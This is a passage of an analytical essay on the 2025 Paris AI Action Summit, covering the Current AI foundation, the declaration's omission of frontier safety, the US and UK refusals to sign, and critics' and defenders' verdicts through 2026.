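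An exchange at the parliamentary hearing shows what they had in mind. The deputy Pierre Pribetich asked how anyone could keep AI open under financial pressure. Tabaka replied that the main issue was whether customers could change cloud provider, because an open model that only one provider offers still locks them in. He had said earlier that Mistral's model reached customers through the infrastructure of Google and Microsoft, with the French provider Scaleway soon to follow. So Europe's best-known alternative to American AI depended partly on American companies for distribution. Tabaka, who worked for one of those companies, said Europe's Data Act had raised the issue but much more needed to happen in practice. Bouverot answered other deputies' questions from that round about energy and public services, but did not answer this one.

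A grant-making foundation cannot make cloud companies open their systems to competitors or stop them buying promising rivals. Governments can, through competition law and regulation, but Bouverot was asking Europe for simpler rules. Current AI also took money from Google, one of the companies it is meant to offer an alternative to. Stanciuc quotes Bdeir as saying of the backers, "They're not investors, they're funders". That is fair about ownership, but a funder's wishes could still influence which projects get support.

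Bdeir has a more promising answer to the question of power. In the interview that Graham wrote up, she told Hanna that governments now want open AI systems because they worry that political decisions in Washington could affect the American companies they depend on. If that worry leads governments to buy open systems for their offices and hospitals, those purchases could reduce their dependence more than $400 million in grants would.

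### A different question from safety

Public-interest AI was good in its own right, but it could not replace the frontier safety work Bouverot had moved from the centre of the summit, because it addresses people's exclusion from AI rather than the technology's dangers. Even if Current AI reached its $2.5 billion target and gave every language in Africa an excellent dataset, the leading companies would be no more obliged than before to test their most powerful models or hold one back.

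Public-interest AI and safety work overlap in places. Current AI lists auditing among its purposes, and better auditing tools could help independent researchers find dangerous behaviour as well as bias. Bdeir argues that when police forces, immigration departments or armies use a closed system and it makes a mistake, nobody outside can examine why. That is a safety argument, though it is more about errors by systems already in use than about loss of control. Even with better tools, auditors could inspect the most powerful closed models only if the company cooperated or a law required it to give them access.

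Openness can also make safety harder. Tabaka told the deputies that Google had chosen not to release Gemini, its most powerful model, as open source, so that it could control how people used it. Google has commercial reasons to say this, but the point is sound. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the modified model privately, and the developer cannot take them back. This hardly matters for a small model that identifies crop diseases, but it matters more as small models become more capable. A programme to spread open AI around the world therefore needs a way to decide which models are too dangerous to release.

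## The unsigned declaration and the verdict of safety advocates

Governments could have begun on that question in the summit's closing declaration, but they left it out. The United States and Britain then refused to sign, and most safety advocates condemned the text. The two refusals can't be counted as support for the advocates, because the American government wanted nearly the opposite of what they wanted and the British position is hard to determine.

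### What the signatories agreed

The Paris statement has six numbered paragraphs. Its signatories want AI to be widely accessible, trustworthy, innovative, good for jobs and sustainable, and want governments to coordinate better. Their main concrete action is a platform for public-interest AI, evidently Current AI. A footnote in the AI Action Summit release names India among the platform's nine founding members, although Current AI's own launch announcement did not list India as a partner. Most of the other actions are observatories, one with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use and a network to study AI's effects on work.

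Fortune reported that safety was absent from the declaration, which is true of frontier safety but not of safety in general. The signatories twice call for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", and the fifth paragraph is about trust and safety. In it they commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", which roughly means disinformation. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the statement. The signatories do not mention weapons, loss of control, frontier models or the testing of models, and they ask nothing of AI companies.

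The next steps lack substance too. The signatories look forward to four meetings, including a summit in Kigali and the World AI Conference in China. They also reaffirm plans for a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel, but UN members had already agreed to both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024.

The comparison with earlier summits is more damaging than the word count. *Leaked*, published by the AI policy newsletter Transformer the week before the summit, compared a draft of the statement with what governments had signed before. At Bletchley they had acknowledged substantial risks from misuse and from "unintended issues of control". At Seoul they had agreed to work out the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This promise was separate from the one the sixteen companies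 made. Although Bouverot had wanted the summit to take stock of earlier agreements, the Paris statement does not mention it.

*Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the text as building on the two earlier declarations. That is generous, because the text praises the earlier work but doesn't add to it.

The critics had little chance of changing the wording. The draft that Transformer obtained was dated 30 January, and the final version matches it almost word for word. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), every EU delegation had voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

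Reports also disagree about how many signed. The BBC gave 60, while others gave 61. The Élysée's French version, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Prime Minister of Canada published the same list. The Élysée probably caused some of the confusion, because its English release of the same day has 73 entries. That list includes Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and adds thirteen organisations, including the UN and the AI company Hugging Face.

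### The American refusal

JD Vance, the American vice-president, addressed the summit on its second day. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said in remarks quoted by Reuters, adding that he would talk about opportunity instead. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, attacked European rules on data protection and online content, and told other countries not to work with authoritarian governments on AI. Hours later it emerged that the United States would not sign the summit's declaration. The White House did not immediately give a reason.

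Accounts of why the United States did not sign are interpretations. heise online's *AI summit in Paris* cites a Politico report that the Americans objected to wording about sustainable and inclusive AI. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* adds that they reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation. A commentator in Worldcrunch thought they objected to the document's whole worldview, not just its wording. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer, based on the draft alone, that signing would not be in the new administration's interests. His prediction deserves some weight, but it does not establish which words, if any, led to the refusal.

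The American refusal to sign is a problem for Bouverot's best argument, that rival powers should concentrate on what they could still agree about. If the reports are right, the Americans objected to inclusion and the environment, two of the themes that had replaced safety. France gave up the focus on severe risks and got China's signature, but still not the American one. But a declaration about frontier safety would hardly have won Vance over either, and CSIS judged that his government agreed with Macron's move away from rights and risks. The change of president in Washington would have caused problems for almost any host in February 2025.

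### The British refusal

Britain gave its reasons in a written parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 26 February. In it, the minister Lord Vallance (2025) said that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security and the challenge AI poses to it. Baroness Twycross (2025) repeated both points almost word for word in a letter to another member of the Lords that July.

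Neither minister said what wording Britain would have accepted. Vallance was asked whether the government meant to suggest amendments, but he did not answer that part of the question. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The government signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it was not objecting to the whole French agenda.

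A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, as at the previous summits, so it does not cover armies' own use of AI. The signatories could still have addressed criminals or terrorists who misuse a civilian model, but they did not. On this reading, Britain's security complaint was a real objection that overlapped with what safety advocates were asking for.

The other reading is that Britain followed the United States. heise online mentions reports that Britain saw little point in a joint declaration without the leading AI nation and did not want to oppose the US. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly that the government might simply be trying to stay on the good side of Trump and American investors. A Downing Street spokesman denied it, saying, "This isn't about the US." The spokesman also complained, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique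 over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, that the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", a phrase that both Vance and Russell could have accepted.

Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government may have sincerely cared about security, wanted to sound more like the Trump administration, or both. The public evidence is not enough to tell which.

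Bouverot does not appear to have commented on either refusal in the French press that month. Her closest remark is about the summit's purpose and appears in NBC News Clone's *Vance warns against 'tightening the screws' on AI in rebuff of Europe*, a reworked copy of an NBC report whose wording may not be exact. "The summit is not to talk about rules and regulations," she said. She wanted to find "coalitions of the willing" to develop, for example, common principles or goals. By that standard, two missing signatures do little harm, because the willing can go ahead without the others. Macron differed on rules, telling the same summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward."

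### What safety advocates wanted from the text

Stuart Russell gave the harshest verdict, calling the leaked draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", as Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports. Andrea Miotti of Control AI said that the heads of the leading companies openly admitted they were racing to build something that could end all life on Earth, and that governments were about to sign a statement that did not mention it.

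An AI governance expert who spoke anonymously to Transformer wanted governments to declare that they intended to prepare for the possibility that companies could, within a few years, build AGI, meaning AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of work. The request was modest, since such a statement would not have committed anyone to a treaty or a ban. It would also have been compatible with the rest of the document, so it is hard to explain its absence by a lack of room.

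The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark that published the 2023 "pause" letter, urged countries not to sign. According to CSIS, the institute found the declaration extremely vague and lacking in ambition. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes a vague document without firm commitments and a summit at which discussion of current harms was also muted. This counts against the idea that Paris turned from speculative dangers to present ones. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, similarly objected in Computer Weekly that the text contained no tools for holding technology companies accountable.

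Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more polite. In a statement that Anthropic published, he thanked the French government before calling the summit a "missed opportunity". He expected AI systems to amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to deal with keeping democracies ahead in AI, the technology's security risks, and its effects on the economy. On security, he asked governments to require companies to be open about their safety plans and to help measure dangers such as assistance with weapons, with outside evaluators taking part.

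Amodei has a commercial interest in some of this, since an American AI company would benefit from the tighter control of the chip supply that he put under his first heading. That heading would also have been very difficult to fit into a declaration that China was meant to sign. Amodei was blunter on a podcast soon afterwards, saying that people would look back in 2026 and 2027 and that some of those at the conference were "going to look like fools" (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2025).

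Peter Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster, was glad that the United States and Britain did not sign the declaration. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, he dismisses it as platitudes, thinks its concern with energy is misplaced, and points out that France had itself signed the Bletchley passage on misuse and control. His criticism is worth hearing because he wasn't hostile to the rest of the French programme. He welcomed the investment in French AI and called Current AI "clearly a good thing".

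Wildeford quotes the British explanation with approval, and his view overlaps with Britain's on security. But neither British minister mentioned loss of control, and Vance had told the summit that he had not come to discuss safety. Wildeford also blames the statement's focus on the wrong issues for splitting the international community. That may be true of the Americans, but a text closer to his wishes might also have split the countries, perhaps with Britain on the other side.

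Some of the criticism went too far. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, argued in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that the meeting was centrally "coordination against AI Safety". It is fairer to say that the summit neglected safety, since nothing in the declaration obstructs safety work and the signatories praised the earlier summits.

### The safety report in a back room

The clearest case of neglect concerns the first International AI Safety Report, not the declaration. The report, which France had backed, came out less than two weeks before the summit. It found evidence that AI could increasingly help with hacking and biological attacks, and discussed the possibility that systems might permanently escape human control, but left open how quickly any of this might happen.

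In Paris the organisers left this report to a side event. Transformer and RUSI both say it was discussed in a "back room", and RUSI adds that participants hurriedly arranged presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks at hotels around the city. Both outlets were unhappy with the summit, but CSIS describes much the same thing in a calmer tone. Yoshua Bengio, who had chaired the report, seemed to be everywhere at the side events, some of which dealt with loss of control, while the leaders in the main hall talked about innovation.

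Bouverot had said that policy should start from the level of scientific consensus. She could reasonably have used a summit session to dispute the report's findings or to stress how much its authors disagreed with one another. The signatories did not even mention the report, although they endorsed a UN scientific panel that did not yet exist.

The Seoul commitments fared similarly. Wildeford found that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI had all published new safety frameworks in the run-up to the summit, so the deadline had some effect. CSIS agrees that many signatories had complied, but says that none presented its framework at the event, where companies showed off new products instead. Wildeford could find no framework from Mistral, which had also signed in Seoul. A public review of compliance in Paris would have embarrassed Mistral, the host country's leading AI company, but there is no evidence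 that the organisers avoided one for that reason.

### Those who thought Paris did well

Many people judged the summit by other measures. Matt Clifford, who had helped the British government prepare the Bletchley summit, praised the wider agenda. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green called the move away from rhetoric about existential threats "welcome", though they too thought the summit had missed an opportunity. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, who run the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, wrote in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that they were pleased AI's own sustainability had reached international politics and expected it to stay there.

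The larger attendance also had value. By CSIS's count, the Paris declaration had about twice as many signatories as Bletchley's and more than five times as many as Seoul's. Seven African countries signed in Paris, compared with three at Bletchley. But the United States, Britain, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines, six of the 28 countries that had signed at Bletchley, did not sign in Paris. CSIS also thought that having so many participants made agreement much harder, which may explain some of the declaration's vagueness.

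Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital offered the best defence. He told Computer Weekly that he had been to many government events that ended in warm words, and that the ones that mattered produced institutions and money. He considered Current AI and the sustainability coalition far more important than the communiqué. The Bletchley summit partly supports his view, since it is remembered at least as much for its testing institutes as for its declaration. Safety advocates who treat the Paris text as the main failure may be overestimating how much such documents matter.

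Paris does worse on Bracken's test when it is applied to safety, though. The nearest equivalent to the safety institutes of 2023 was INESIA, France's new evaluation body, which Wildeford describes as mainly a joint programme of existing organisations without new resources.

### Did Paris break the series?

Soon after the summit, European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to such meetings. But India held the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in Delhi in February 2026, and safety did not return to the title. Russell used the occasion to call on world leaders to act together against an AI "arms race" between companies, according to The European Conservative's *Top Scientist*. He had wanted governments to have this discussion in Paris a year earlier.

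France itself kept to its approach for a while. When it hosted the G7 at Évian in June 2026, it invited the heads of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral to a working lunch with the leaders. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* traces the practice of seating leading companies beside governments to the Paris summit.

By the end of 2026 governments were again taking up AI safety, mostly outside France. In November the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, and Macron himself called for common evaluation of frontier models. On 30 November *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

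This sequence does not show that Paris drove safety out of the series and left governments to rebuild the discussion in other forums. Washington had changed its policy before the summit opened, and Britain and the United States might have lost interest in safety summits whoever had organised the third. The later revival probably owes more to what AI systems could do by 2026 than to regret about Paris. Within days of the summit, Wildeford had predicted that opinion would shift again by 2026. He expected it to settle between the extremes, as he thought it had over COVID, when people first dismissed the threat and then predicted that it would change society for good.

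The Paris summit did cause a delay. Governments had meant to have proposals on severe-risk thresholds ready by February 2025, and that date passed without comment at the summit. The move to the G20 also has a drawback that Bouverot would recognise, because most of the hundred or so countries she brought to Paris are not members.
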